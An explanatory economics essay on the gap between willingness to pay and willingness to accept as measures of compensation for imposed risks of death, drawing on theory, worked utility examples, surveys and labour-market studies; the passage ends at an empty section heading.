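# Willingness to accept and willingness to pay as prices for imposed risk

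## The two measures and how far apart standard theory allows them to be

Economists use willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) to put a money value on a change in a person's circumstances, including a change in her chance of dying. WTP is the most she would pay for an improvement, and WTA is the least she would take in exchange for a worsening. For a long time most economists treated the choice between them as a technicality, because under the usual assumptions the two amounts are nearly equal.

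The choice between the two measures matters more when a risk is imposed, meaning that one party creates it for others who have not agreed to bear it. Suppose a company developing advanced AI raises everybody's chance of death by 1 in 10,000 and owes them a payment for that. Should the payment be what people would pay to remove the risk (willingness to pay) or what they would demand to bear it (willingness to accept)? In surveys and experiments, the second amount is usually several times larger than the first, and some people say no amount would be enough. How surprising this is depends on how far apart standard economic theory allows the two measures to be, which depends heavily on the size of the risk.

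### Two starting points

Suppose a person could be in either of two states of the world, which differ only in that her risk of death is 1 in 10,000 higher in one of them. Under WTP, she starts in the riskier state with no claim to the safer one, so she has to buy it if she wants it. Under WTA, she starts with a claim to the safer state, and anyone who wants to take it away has to buy it from her. Economists and lawyers use the word "entitlement" for a recognised claim to a state of affairs that others must buy or respect. Anyone who picks one of the two measures has therefore already decided, perhaps without noticing, who holds the entitlement.

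The reference point is the state from which a person counts a change as a gain or a loss. It is a fact about her psychology, whereas an entitlement is a matter of law or morals. The two usually coincide, but not always. Someone who has lived beside a smelter for twenty years may regard its fumes as normal and count cleaner air as a gain, even if the law has entitled her to cleaner air all along. The reference point plays no role in the standard theory, where only the entitlement matters because it fixes the level of welfare that the payment has to preserve.

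The economist John Hicks introduced both measures in 1939 under names still in use (Linnerooth 1982, *Murdering Statistical Lives*). For a worsening, WTA is the "compensating variation", the sum that restores a person to her original level of welfare after the change. Her willingness to pay to prevent the worsening is the "equivalent variation", the sum whose loss would leave her exactly as badly off as the worsening itself.

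Economists usually express the value people place on reducing risks of death as the value of a statistical life (VSL). This is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. The VSL is a marginal rate, like a price per litre, and does not imply that anyone would accept $10 million to die.

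Much of the evidence for such figures comes from stated-preference surveys, which ask people to value or choose between described options with no real transaction. Researchers have mostly used these surveys to ask about WTP. Whittington, Adamowicz and Lloyd-Smith report in *Asking Willingness-to-Accept Questions in Stated Preference Surveys* that researchers increasingly face policy problems for which a WTA question seems the reasonable choice. Most still hesitate to ask it because they distrust the answers and are unsure when the question is appropriate.

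### Why the gap should be small

In the standard model, a person's welfare depends on a whole bundle of goods, and she can make up for a small loss of one with a bit more of the others. Her WTA for a slightly more dangerous road is the sum of money that would buy enough other goods to restore her welfare. Her WTP for a slightly safer road is the most she would take from her spending on other goods to pay for it. In *The Willingness to Accept Value of Statistical Life*, Guria, Leung and colleagues (2005) expect WTA to exceed WTP by a few per cent at most if goods can replace one another and the sums are a small part of a person's wealth.

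One can say exactly what separates them. Write WTP(y) for what a person with income y would pay to move from the riskier state to the safer one. Now put her in the riskier state, but hand her an extra sum equal to her WTA. By the definition of WTA she is as well off as she would be in the safer state with income y. How much would she now pay to get to the safer state? Exactly the sum she has just received, since paying it lands her in the safer state with income y, which is no better and no worse than where she stands. So

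WTA = WTP(y + WTA).

The least a person would accept to go without a safety improvement equals the most she would pay for it if she were richer by that same amount. The two measures differ only because of this extra income. Weber (2003), in *An exact relation between willingness to pay and willingness to accept*, shows that if one measure is known as a function of income, the other can be computed from it.

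From the same identity the economist Robert Sugden derived a rule of thumb, which Horowitz and McConnell (2000), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay and the Income Effect*, put to heavy use. Call the income effect the amount by which a person's WTP rises when her income rises by a dollar. Then, approximately,

income effect = 1 − WTP/WTA.

If a person's willingness to accept (WTA) is twice her willingness to pay (WTP), the income effect is one half, meaning that an extra $100 of income would raise her WTP by $50. That is implausible for most goods, and a more plausible income effect keeps the two measures close. Suppose that, whatever her income, she would pay 1 per cent of it for some improvement in safety. The income effect is then one cent in the dollar, and her WTA exceeds her WTP by about 1 per cent.

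In 1976, Robert Willig had reached a similar result for changes in prices. Randall and Stoll (1980), in *Consumer's surplus in commodity space*, analyzed changes in quantity, the relevant case for safety because nobody can choose how much clean air or road safety to buy at a posted price. These two works are usually cited for the expectation that the two measures differ by a few percentage points. Jones-Lee (1974), in *The Value of Changes in the Probability of Death or Injury*, supplied the formal theory for risks of death. The sum of money that would keep a person's welfare constant, plotted against her risk, forms a curve that bends but has no corner at her current risk. She would therefore require more money to accept a large increase in risk than she would pay for an equal decrease, while for a very small change the price per unit of risk is the same in both directions.

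Loss aversion would produce a corner, because people who give a loss more weight than an equal gain would price even a very small increase in risk well above an equally small decrease. The endowment effect, in which people ask more to part with a thing than they would pay to get it, has the same form.

The Coase theorem, a staple of law and economics, depends on there being no corner. It holds that parties who can bargain without cost will settle on the same use of a resource whoever held the right to it at the start. Isoni (2011), in *The Willingness-To-Accept/Willingness-To-Pay Disparity in Repeated Markets*, points out that this fails if people regard improvements and deteriorations as highly asymmetrical. Who holds the right then affects how the resource is used as well as who pays. A public with a right to be free of a risk might refuse every offer a developer could make, yet without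 that right might be unable to raise enough to buy the developer off.

### Goods that nothing replaces

The argument for a small gap assumed that other goods can make up for the one a person loses. Hanemann (1991), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, dropped that assumption and found that the two measures can then lie very far apart without any departure from ordinary preferences. He thought economists had misread Randall and Stoll's result as a general promise of near-equality. On his analysis the gap depends on a ratio:

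income elasticity of demand for the good ÷ elasticity of substitution between the good and everything else.

The income elasticity is the percentage by which demand for the good grows when income grows by 1 per cent. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily other goods can replace it. The income elasticity divided by the elasticity of substitution shows how fast the value a person places on a little more of the good rises with her income, so it is related to the income effect in Sugden's rule. With an income elasticity of 1 and an elasticity of substitution of 2, the quotient is one half and the gap stays small. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.02 instead, the quotient is 50.

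If a shop runs out of one brand of chocolate, another will do. A second view of the mountains may be pleasant to gain, but no purchase can make up for losing the only one. Amiran and Hagen (2003), in *Willingness To Pay and Willingness To Accept*, later showed that the gap can be infinite even when the good has some substitutes, a result Hanemann accepted. This requires that, past a certain loss, no quantity of market goods can make the person as well off as she was before.

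Some of the evidence fits. Horowitz and McConnell collected results from 45 studies and found that the ratio of WTA to WTP, the usual measure of the gap, tends to be larger the less a good resembles an ordinary market good. It is largest for public and non-market goods, a group that includes health and safety. Guria and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment by Jason Shogren and others in which the gap for a candy bar disappeared as people gained experience of the market, while the gap for a small risk of food poisoning remained. In *Experiments on the Difference between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1993), the presence of a substitute narrowed the gap, but the gap remained significant.

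Limited substitution therefore seems to widen the gap between the two measures, but Sugden doubts that it widens it enough. With his examples in mind, Guria and colleagues write that Hanemann's elasticities would need "phenomenally implausible" values to produce gaps as large as those people report. They add that most people know a car is riskier than a bus or a train but drive anyway because it is quicker and more comfortable. People who trade safety for convenience in this way treat it as a good that has substitutes.

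Nobody can look up the elasticity of substitution for a nature reserve or a point of mortality risk, so Hanemann's explanation is hard to refute directly. Horowitz and McConnell tested it with Sugden's rule instead, since economists do have estimates of how WTP varies with income. The average ratio in their collection, about seven, implies an income effect of 0.86. For health and public goods it is over 0.9, which means that a person who won $100 in a lottery would spend more than $90 of it on the safety measure in the survey. Since income effects across all goods cannot add up to more than one, she could not do this for both cleaner air and safer food.

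Horowitz and McConnell calculated that standard theory could explain the WTA/WTP ratios for health and safety only if WTP rose by 80 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income, an income elasticity of 80. The highest elasticity they found in the literature was about 1. They also checked the 27 experiments that had measured the effect of income on WTP directly, so that the ratios and elasticities they compared came from the same people. Every elasticity in those experiments was below 1.

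Approximation error in the rule cannot explain the discrepancy. By the exact identity, 1 − WTP/WTA is the average income effect between income y and income y + WTA, so the true income effect must be at least as large as the rule implies somewhere in that range. For a coffee mug, the range is only a few dollars wide. Horowitz and McConnell concluded that substitution does not adequately explain the gap, and their arithmetic is hard to dispute for the modest stakes in most of these studies.

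### Pricing a risk of death

This result depends on the stakes being modest. Death is the clearest case of a loss that money cannot compensate for, and a worked example shows where that begins to matter.

Suppose a person has $2 million, and let w be her wealth in units of $2 million, so that w = 1 today. If she lives, her utility is u(w) = 6 − 1/w. If she dies, it is 0, which assumes that she does not care what happens to her money after her death. At her current wealth, her utility if she lives is 5 and her marginal utility of wealth is 1. She therefore trades risk for money at a rate of 5 units of wealth per expected death, so her VSL is $10 million.

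Let p be the risk. Her WTP to be rid of it, P, leaves her as well off in safety as she was under the risk with her money intact:

u(w − P) = (1 − p)u(w).

Her WTA for bearing it, A, leaves her as well off under the risk as she was without it:

(1 − p)u(w + A) = u(w).

With w = 1 these solve to P = 5p/(1 + 5p) and A = 5p/(1 − 6p), in units of $2 million.

| Risk of death | WTP to remove it | WTA to bear it | WTA/WTP |
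|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $999.50 | $1,000.60 | 1.001 |
| 1% | about $95,000 | about $106,000 | 1.12 |
| 10% | about $667,000 | $2.5 million | 3.75 |
| 15% | about $857,000 | $15 million | 17.5 |
| 1 in 6 | about $909,000 | no finite sum | none |

At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the two measures differ by $1.10. The difference comes from the income effect, as an extra dollar of wealth raises what she would pay for safety by about a tenth of a cent. Her VSL rises by 2.2 per cent for each 1 per cent of extra wealth, well above the estimates Horowitz and McConnell found for WTP. This tends to widen the gap, but the sum is too small a part of her wealth for that to matter.

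At a 1 in 6 risk of death, the compensation she would need becomes infinite. Her utility if she survives approaches 6 as she gets richer but never reaches it. With five chances in six of surviving, her expected utility therefore stays below 5, its current level, however large the payment. Amiran and Hagen described this situation, in which market goods can no longer compensate. Linnerooth, following Michael Jones-Lee, writes of a "maximum-acceptable risk", a level of risk, probably well short of certain death, beyond which no payment would be enough.

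The compensation rises because each extra dollar is worth less to a person who already has many, and because money is worth nothing to her if she is dead. Linnerooth emphasizes the second reason, describing money and the chance of survival as complementary goods, each worth more when there is more of the other. In this example, the first reason accounts for most of the increase. If each extra dollar were worth as much as the last, a 10 per cent risk would require $1.1 million in compensation, compared with a WTP of $1 million.

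WTA can be infinite even when the loss is finite. At 1 in 6 she loses a sixth of her expected utility, which is large but finite. The philosopher John Broome, whom Linnerooth quotes, illustrated the point with roses. Perhaps no number of roses would compensate someone for a day of rain, but nobody would conclude that fine weather is infinitely valuable. Money measures large losses better than roses do, but some losses are too large for it as well. Linnerooth objects that a rose is worth as much in the rain as in the sun, whereas money is worth less to a person who is less likely to live to spend it.

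WTP differs because a person's means limit it. The woman in the example would pay at most about $1.67 million to escape certain death, because she would rather die than live with less than a third of a million dollars. That threshold is a quirk of the formula. Linnerooth notes that some people may consider no degree of poverty or debt as bad as death, in which case only their resources would limit their WTP.

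The threshold of 1 in 6 also depends on the formula chosen for u(w). The formula 5 + ln w gives the same utility today and the same VSL of $10 million, but it has no threshold. A person would require about $3.4 million to accept a risk of 1 in 6 and about $295 million to accept a risk of one half, and some finite sum would be enough for any risk short of certain death. With 5.5 − 1/(2w²), which also gives the same VSL, no sum is enough for a risk of 1 in 11 or higher. A person's behaviour towards small risks would not reveal which of the three formulas describes her, because at a risk of 1 in 10,000 they all give a WTP and a WTA within a dollar of $1,000.

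A refusal is an answer that no finite sum would be enough. Survey researchers often call it a protest response when they interpret it as an objection to the question. Refusing any sum for a one-in-six chance of death can be the considered answer of someone whose preferences satisfy every axiom of standard theory, but the theory does not allow the same person to refuse any sum for a 1 in 10,000 chance.

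There are therefore two gaps between WTA and WTP. One occurs for large risks of death, and ordinary theory predicts it without any appeal to psychology or ethics. The other appears in people's answers about tiny risks, where ordinary theory predicts almost no gap. Suppose the woman with $2 million would pay $1,000 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 but asked for $4,000 to bear it. By the exact identity, she would pay $4,000 to remove the same risk if she had $2,004,000, so a 0.2 per cent increase in her wealth would quadruple the amount she would pay.

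## What people say and do when asked to price a change in risk

Answers like hers are common. In a much-quoted example from 1980, the economist Richard Thaler posed two questions. In the first, a person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having caught a disease that kills quickly and painlessly, and Thaler asked for the most she would pay for a cure. In the second, researchers want volunteers to run the same risk with no cure for sale, and he asked for the least she would accept to take part. Later writers quote answers of $200 and $10,000, which imply VSLs of $200,000 and $10 million. Thaler offered these as typical replies to an informal question, without a sample size or an average, so the ratio of 50 is closer to an anecdote than a measurement. Under standard theory, the two amounts would differ by about 1 per cent for the woman with $2 million in the worked example above.

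*Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a dataset of survey answers from 2,058 American adults. Each person answered one version of Thaler's problem by picking an amount from a ten-step scale that runs from $10 to $5 million or more. Those asked what they would pay for an injection against a virus they might already have caught chose step 3.27 on average, where step 3 is $1,000 and step 4 is $10,000. Those asked what they would have to be paid to join a vaccine trial, with the same 1 in 1,000 risk of a fatal infection, chose step 6.82 on average, where step 6 is $100,000 and step 7 is $250,000. In a later round of the survey, the averages were 3.23 and 7.24. Because the steps are uneven, the averages do not convert exactly into dollars, but the typical answers differ by a factor of roughly 100.

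The direction of the change is probably only part of the reason. In the first version, people are exposed by accident at the cinema, and the injections go to the highest bidder. In the second, the volunteer lets scientists test a vaccine on her in a laboratory. Somebody who dislikes being a test subject, or who doubts the scientists' estimate of the risk, will ask for more for that reason, and the survey provides no way to separate such worries from a reluctance to bear a new risk.

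### Refusing a riskier product

Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987), in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, used the same setting for increases and decreases in risk and asked about less serious harms. At a shopping mall and a hardware store in Greensboro, North Carolina, interviewers showed more than 1,500 people a fictitious new insecticide or toilet bowl cleaner with a professionally printed label. They told each shopper what the current product cost ($10 for the insecticide, $2 for the cleaner) and that it caused two kinds of injury, each 15 times for every 10,000 bottles. For people without young children, the injuries were inhalation and skin poisoning from the insecticide, or eye burns and gassing from the cleaner, which gives off a toxic gas when mixed with bleach. For parents of children under five, child poisoning replaced skin poisoning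 or eye burns.

Each shopper said how much more she would pay for versions that removed one risk or both, or that cut both by 5 or 10 per 10,000. The last question was what discount she would want on a version that caused one extra injury of each kind per 10,000 bottles. If she would not take the bottle even for free, the interviewer asked what payment would persuade her to use it.

Most shoppers refused to accept the increase in risk at any price. In an earlier trial of the questionnaire, with an increase of 5 per 10,000 instead of 1, almost everyone refused. The table shows the share who refused in the main survey, the average discount the others wanted, and the average payment shoppers offered for five fewer injuries of each kind. The last two columns are ratios calculated from those figures.

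| Injuries | Would not buy at any price | Discount for one more of each | Payment for five fewer of each | Ratio per injury | Lowest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhalation and skin poisoning | 77.2% | $2.86 | $1.04 | 13.8 | 2.8 |
| Inhalation and child poisoning | 68.1% | $3.19 | $1.84 | 8.7 | 1.7 |
| Gassing and eye burns | 61.5% | $5.52 | $0.65 | 42.5 | 8.5 |
| Gassing and child poisoning | 74.3% | $1.28 | $0.99 | 6.5 | 1.3 |

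To calculate the ratio per injury, Viscusi and colleagues compared the discount for one more injury with a fifth of the payment for five fewer. This assumes that avoiding one injury is worth a fifth as much as avoiding five, which the shoppers' other answers make doubtful. Insecticide buyers without young children would pay $1.04 to remove the first five injuries of each kind but only another $0.34 to remove the next five, so removing the first one may have been worth much more than a fifth of $1.04. But nobody should pay more to avoid one injury than to avoid five, so the full payment is the most that avoiding one could have been worth. Dividing the discount by the full payment therefore gives the lowest possible ratio, shown in the last column. These ratios are all above 1, though only slightly for gassing and child poisoning.

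Both ratios leave out the people who refused a riskier bottle at any price. They were the majority in every group, but the typical shopper would pay extra for a safer bottle.

Shoppers also cared a great deal about eliminating the risk. The insecticide buyers would pay $0.34 to remove the middle five injuries but $2.41 to remove the last five, which made the product safe. *Twin-2K-500* has a similar pattern. A third version of the disease problem offered an injection that cut the risk from 4 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. The average answer was step 2.20, not far above $100, although this injection removes as much risk as the full cure. But a preference for complete safety cannot explain the refusals in Greensboro, because the shoppers started from 15 injuries per 10,000 bottles and a sixteenth would not take away any guarantee of safety.

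Viscusi and colleagues suggest that people exaggerate any increase above the level of risk they are used to. They leave open whether shoppers misjudged the size of the increase or understood it and minded it more. Some of the refusals may have a more ordinary explanation. "I wouldn't buy that" is a natural reply to what looks like market research, and a shopper who turns down one toilet cleaner loses very little because there are others on the shelf. Someone living under an imposed risk can't switch to an alternative so easily.

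### The same question in both directions

Guria and colleagues designed their survey of road risk in New Zealand to remove that easy way out and to stop people from treating the questions as a negotiation. It ran in 1997 and 1998 for the country's Land Transport Safety Authority. Interviewers visited people at home for 45 to 50 minutes and spent the first half preparing them for the questions by going over what various injuries are like, how risky the region's roads are, how the household compares with the average, and what else sums from $20 to $5,000 could buy.

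Respondents then imagined that their household had to move. Area X had the same road risk and cost of living as their home. In Area Y, everyone in the household faced a 20 per cent higher risk of death or injury on the roads, but living there was cheaper. A computer picked the initial saving at random from $20, $100 and $400 a year. It then raised the saving if the respondent preferred Area X, or lowered it if she preferred Area Y, until she found it hard to choose. The saving at that point was her WTA. The WTP question worked the same way but replaced Area Y with a safer and more expensive Area Z.

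The survey did not offer staying put as an option, because people might prefer their present home for reasons unrelated to road safety. Respondents only had to choose between places to live, as people do anyway, and named a price only if $5,000 a year was still too little.

The most important comparison comes from 510 people who considered both a 20 per cent increase and a 20 per cent cut in road risk. Their median WTA was NZ$2,250 a year and their median WTP was NZ$275, a ratio of just over 8. By the identity in the first section, if a household that gave both median answers had its income rise by $2,250, it would spend 88 cents of every extra dollar on a 20 per cent cut in road risk. The two sets of answers differ most at the ends. 89 people would pay $10 a year or less for the safer area, while only 10 would accept $10 or less for the more dangerous one. 148 people wanted more than $5,000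 to accept the increase, while 35 would pay more than $5,000 for the cut.

The means are harder to interpret, because more than 90 of the 510 said that no finite sum would make them consider Area Y, and a mean needs a number for each of them. Guria and colleagues counted every refusal, and every answer above $20,000, as $20,000. That gave a mean WTA of $6,280 and a mean WTP of $1,672, a ratio of 3.8, from which they cautiously concluded that WTA is at least three or four times WTP. But the refusals alone contribute at least $3,500 of the $6,280, and with a cap of $50,000 the mean WTA would have exceeded $11,500. The cap largely determines the ratio of the means but doesn't affect the ratio of the medians, which is the better guide to what a typical household said.

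The survey passed checks that many others fail. Neither the starting amount on the screen nor the order of the questions had a detectable effect on people's final answers. People in such surveys often pay little attention to the size of the risk, so Guria and colleagues asked a second group of 501 people to value a 50 per cent reduction instead of a 20 per cent one. The median WTP rose from $275 to $600, a little over twice as much for two and a half times the reduction. They did not run the same check on WTA. Every respondent considered a 20 per cent increase, so we can't tell whether people would have asked for half as much for a 10 per cent increase, or whether $2,250 was their price for any increase at all.

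These moves were hypothetical, but the gap also persisted in a food-poisoning experiment by Jason Shogren and others, where participants had market experience and the risky good was a sandwich that nobody had screened for contamination. Guria and colleagues offer an explanation that would cover both the sandwich and the roads. When a person considers paying for a small reduction in a small risk, she thinks about how likely it is that nothing will happen to her either way, but when she considers taking money to bear more risk, she thinks about how she would feel if she had an accident after accepting the payment. The gap did close for a candy bar, which doesn't prompt that thought.

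If they are right, part of what people demand is compensation for the possibility that they will blame themselves. That part would not apply in the same way to an imposed risk, because a person who was never asked has no decision of her own to regret, though she may well blame whoever exposed her.

### How the ratio varies with the good

The New Zealand medians are close to the average WTA/WTP ratio of 7.2 that *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 2002) found across all kinds of goods. *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) found a lower average of 3.28 overall, with 6.23 for environmental goods and 5.09 for health and safety.

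Some of the fall from 7.2 to 3.28 probably comes from a different way of averaging. Tunçel and Hammitt used the logarithm of the ratio, which keeps a few enormous ratios from dominating the result. If two studies find ratios of 2 and 50, the ordinary average is 26, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 10. The gap has also narrowed in more recent studies, and changes in what researchers study and how they study it explain only part of this.

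Tunçel and Hammitt agree with Horowitz and McConnell that hypothetical questions and weak methods cannot account for the whole gap. Unlike Horowitz and McConnell, they found significantly smaller gaps in experiments where participants do best by stating their true value, because bluffing can only cost them money. They also found smaller gaps among people with experience of valuing the good, either in real markets or through repeated trials. Few people have experience of selling their own safety, so one would expect the gaps for road deaths and food poisoning to be towards the upper end of the range.

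For health care the gap is much smaller. Fifteen estimates, from studies mostly of services such as a visit to a family doctor or an hour of care at home, have an average ratio of 1.73. Nine other estimates compared median answers, and their median ratio was exactly 1, meaning no gap. Applying these figures to risks of death would be a mistake, because the services are familiar and losing one consultation is a small loss. Studies of traffic, workplace and product safety have generally found larger ratios.

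In the six health care studies whose individual answers other researchers could pool, about 14 per cent of people gave zero for their WTP, their WTA or both. Leaving them out gives a ratio of 1.86, while replacing each zero with a small positive amount makes the ratio much larger. People may answer zero because the service is worthless to them, because they object to paying for it or because they did not follow the question, and researchers cannot tell which from the data. Any single ratio for a whole population therefore depends on how the analyst treats both the people who answer zero and those who, like some of the New Zealanders, refuse any sum.

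There is little evidence about safety in particular. The ratio of 5.09 for health and safety is based on 11 studies. By comparison, the OECD's *Sources and characteristics of meta data on VSL* covers more than 4,000 of economists' values for risks of death, from over 50 years of research.

### Workers who change jobs

Economists can use wages to see what people do, as opposed to what they say they would do. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safe ones that are otherwise alike, and American regulators usually derive the VSL from that difference. If the extra pay measures WTA, and WTA is seven times WTP, then a VSL of $7 million from wages would correspond to a VSL of only $1 million based on WTP. Many safety rules that now pass a cost-benefit test would fail if regulators used the lower figure.

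W. Kip Viscusi, the first author of the Greensboro survey, thinks this worry is unfounded. In *Reference-Dependence Effects in Benefit Assessment* (2015), he reports no evidence that reference points significantly affect estimates of the VSL from the labour market. He bases this on work he did with two other economists on men who changed jobs.

One study used data on 2,036 American men from a household survey that recorded their wages and occupations every two years from 1993 to 2001. It used official counts of deaths at work to calculate a death rate for each of 720 combinations of industry and occupation, gave each man the rate for his kind of job, and compared changes in the men's wages with changes in their risk. The raise a man received for moving to a more dangerous job, per unit of added risk, is a measure of WTA, and the pay cut he took to move to a safer job, per unit of risk avoided,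 is a measure of WTP. About 46 per cent of the job changers moved to more dangerous work and 51 per cent to safer work. The preferred calculation also allowed for schooling, union membership, region and differences in how fast each man's wages were growing anyway.

When the three economists assumed the same rate for increases and decreases in risk, they obtained a VSL of about $8 million in 2001 dollars. At that rate, each worker earns about $400 more a year for an extra 5 deaths per 100,000 workers a year. When they let the rates differ, they found no statistically significant gap between WTA and WTP, though WTA was 17 per cent higher on average across ten comparisons.

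The non-significant result is consistent with a range of ratios. The preferred calculation ruled out a ratio of about 3 or more, and a ratio of 2 when the death rates were three-year averages. Simpler versions, which did not allow for each man's own rate of wage growth, could not rule out ratios of 5 or 6. The study is therefore good evidence that these wages do not show the sevenfold gap found in surveys, but weaker evidence that there is no gap at all.

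The gap might really be smaller at work. Workers see the hazards of a job firsthand, consider job offers several times in their lives and have a lot at stake each time. They also move between one very small risk and another, so they never give up complete safety. But a pay cut is also a loss, which ought to make workers reluctant to pay for safety and so widen the gap. In experiments on water quality, Viscusi notes, the reference point for cost was particularly influential, but no such effect is apparent in the wages.

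But people with a large gap may be missing from the data. Suppose that employers pay $800 a year for each extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death, which is the $8 million rate. Consider a worker who would want $2,000 to accept that much extra risk but would give up only $400 to remove the same amount, a ratio of 5. She would turn down both a riskier job that paid $800 more and a safer job that paid $800 less, so she would never appear in a study of people who change jobs. The men who did move to riskier work were those for whom $800 was enough, and those who moved to safer work thought the safety was worth at least $800. Both groups traded at the market rate, so their wages would show no gap, however many people like her stayed in their jobs.

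The three economists tried to correct for this by estimating how likely each man was to change jobs at all. They again found no significant gap, but this time they could not rule out a ratio of 5.

Self-selection limits what we can learn about imposed risk from job data, even if everyone's willingness to accept equals their willingness to pay. Employers only need to attract enough workers, and they attract the people who mind the danger least. A company that raises everybody's risk by 1 in 10,000 also endangers people who would never have taken the dangerous job. If it pays each person $800, some will be better off, but the worker in the example will get $1,200 less than the minimum she would have accepted.

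The surveys include people like her, but the risks they describe are also ones that a person could turn down. The volunteer could stay at home, the shopper could leave the bottle on the shelf and the New Zealander could choose Area X, so their answers estimate what it would take to get their consent. None of these studies measured what people would demand from someone who had already exposed them to a risk without asking.

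## The case for paying what the exposed would accept

Some economists think that a company that has exposed people to a risk owes them their WTA, the least they would have accepted beforehand to consent to it. The simplest reason is that if people are entitled to be free of the risk, the company has to buy their consent at a price they would accept. Paying them only their WTP treats them as if they had to buy back their own safety.

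Take again the woman who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death but wants $4,000 to bear one. If a company imposes the risk and sends her $1,000, she is still $3,000 short of what would leave her as well off as before. The choice of measure also affects which risks companies run. Suppose this company expects to make $2,000 for every person it exposes. If it owes each of them $1,000, it will go ahead, even though the $2,000 it makes from exposing her is less than the $4,000 she would have required to consent.

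The British economist E. J. Mishan argued in the 1960s for legal "amenity rights" to goods such as quiet and clean air. Airlines and factories would have had to buy these rights from the people they disturbed. The Canadian economist Jack Knetsch, in the journal *Environmental Values*, holds that the proper measure of any loss is what people would demand to accept it. In *Why the WTA–WTP Disparity Matters*, Brown and Gregory (1999) warn that environmental managers who use WTP where WTA is appropriate will tend to undervalue what they manage. They concede that credible methods for estimating WTA are lacking.

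Courts face the same choice when they decide whether somebody was negligent. Under one version of the test, a defendant is negligent if preventing the accident would have cost less than the expected harm. Hoffman and Spitzer (1993), in *Willingness to Pay vs. Willingness to Accept*, apply this test to the English case of Bessie Stone, who was standing across the street from a cricket club when a ball came over the fence and hit her on the head. Only a few balls had been hit out of the ground before. Suppose a higher fence would have cost $100, and Stone would have paid $50 to remove the risk but demanded $150 to accept it. The club was then negligent if the court measures the expected harm by her WTA, but not if it uses her WTP.

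Hoffman and Spitzer, who invented these figures, do not think they show that the court should use WTA. The court cannot choose between the figures without knowing whether Stone had a right to be free of stray cricket balls, but the comparison of costs and benefits was supposed to help it decide what her rights were. The reasoning is circular whenever the two measures differ enough to change the result. The argument from ownership therefore works only if someone has already established the claim to safety on other grounds.

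### Repairing a loss

Knetsch's second argument is based on people's welfare and does not depend on who has the legal right. Suppose a factory contaminates the clean spring a village drinks from, raising each villager's risk of death by 1 in 10,000. A filter that removes the risk would cost $2,000 per villager. Each villager would pay $1,000 for the filter, but would want $4,000 to accept the contamination.

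Analysts usually treat the filter as an improvement, since it makes the water safer than it is today. They would ask for the villagers' WTP, get $1,000 and conclude that the filter is not worth buying. Knetsch would object as follows.

1. People are loss averse, and their reference point is the state they regard as normal.
2. The villagers regard the clean spring as normal, so the contamination is a loss that they are still suffering.
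3. The filter would undo part or all of that loss. Its value to them is the value of being rid of a loss, which is larger than the value of a gain.
4. The right question is therefore how much they would need in order to be as well off without the filter as they would be with clean water. The answer is $4,000, and the filter is easily worth its price.

On this view, the choice between WTP and WTA depends on the normal state, not on the direction of the change. WTP is right for improvements beyond the normal state. WTA is usually more accurate for everything below it, including a reduction in a risk that somebody else created. A regulator who asks people what they would pay to reduce an imposed risk would be asking the wrong question, even though the reduction would improve their present situation.

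The argument has an awkward consequence. Suppose the next village's spring has always contained arsenic from the local rock, which adds the same 1 in 10,000 to the risk of death. Those villagers regard their water as normal, so they would value a filter as a gain, at $1,000, and would not get one. An official with only one filter to give away would have to send it to the first village, even though the same number of people would die in each village without it. One can accept that the first village has a grievance the second lacks and still doubt that clean water benefits its members more.

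Another problem is that a polluter could save money by waiting. Children who grow up in the first village after the contamination may come to think of dirty water as normal, and the factory would then owe $1,000 a head for leaving it dirty instead of $4,000. The argument from ownership avoids this problem, because a right to clean water need not lapse when people get used to dirty water. But some rights do lapse with time. A squatter who has occupied land for long enough can become its owner, and Knetsch and the legal scholar David Cohen have defended that rule by appeal to the gap between WTA and WTP.

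If people may well lose something they enjoy anyway, Knetsch would also discount its value according to their chance of keeping it. Hoffman and Spitzer object that if this chance depends on what a court is likely to decide, the reasoning becomes circular again, because the court would need to know its own decision before it could value the loss. If it depends on what people honestly expect, they have a reason to misreport their expectations once money depends on them. People's expectations also conflict. The villagers may think of the river as drinking water while the factory's owner thinks of it as a drain, and a judge needs a moral reason to prefer one view. The same problem arises with AI, where people may disagree about what level of risk is normal.

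### What poor people can offer

A person's WTP is limited by her means. If a company paid people their WTP, it would owe at most $500 to someone who has only $500 and cannot borrow, even for exposing her to certain death. WTA has no such limit, because the company provides the money. This is a strong reason to prefer WTA for people who think that a poor person's life should not be cheap to endanger.

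This reason is weaker for small risks, where the limit is rarely what keeps WTP low. The woman in the first worked example has $2 million and preferences that follow the standard theory. Suppose she has a sister with the same preferences but only $1 million. The same formulas give the following amounts.

| Risk of death | Wealth | WTP to remove it | WTA to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $2 million | about $1,000 | about $1,000 |
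| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | about $200 | about $200 |
| 10% | $2 million | about $667,000 | $2.5 million |
| 10% | $1 million | about $167,000 | about $286,000 |

For the small risk, moving from WTP to WTA does nothing for the poorer sister. She would get a fifth of what the richer one gets either way. For the large risk, she would get more dollars than before but fall further behind, from a quarter of her sister's amount to about a ninth. The exact fractions depend on the formula for utility, but the reason for them is more general. A dollar is worth more to someone who has few of them, so fewer dollars make up for a given danger.

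The survey answers do not follow this theory, and WTA might vary less with income in practice than in the table. But people who badly need money will tend to accept less, and a company that had to pay everyone their WTA would still find it cheapest to put its dangerous plant in a poor district. Paying everyone the same amount for the same risk would remove that incentive, whether the amount is based on WTA or WTP.

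Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, describe a different way rights and wealth are connected. They imagine two neighbours, Taney, who likes to make noise, and Marshall, who likes silence. What Marshall would pay for silence may depend on how rich he is. But his wealth also depends on the law, because he is richer if Taney has to buy his permission to make noise than if Marshall has to pay Taney to stop. Relative to their other wealth, a right to safety would be worth most to people who own little else.

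### Taking first and paying afterwards

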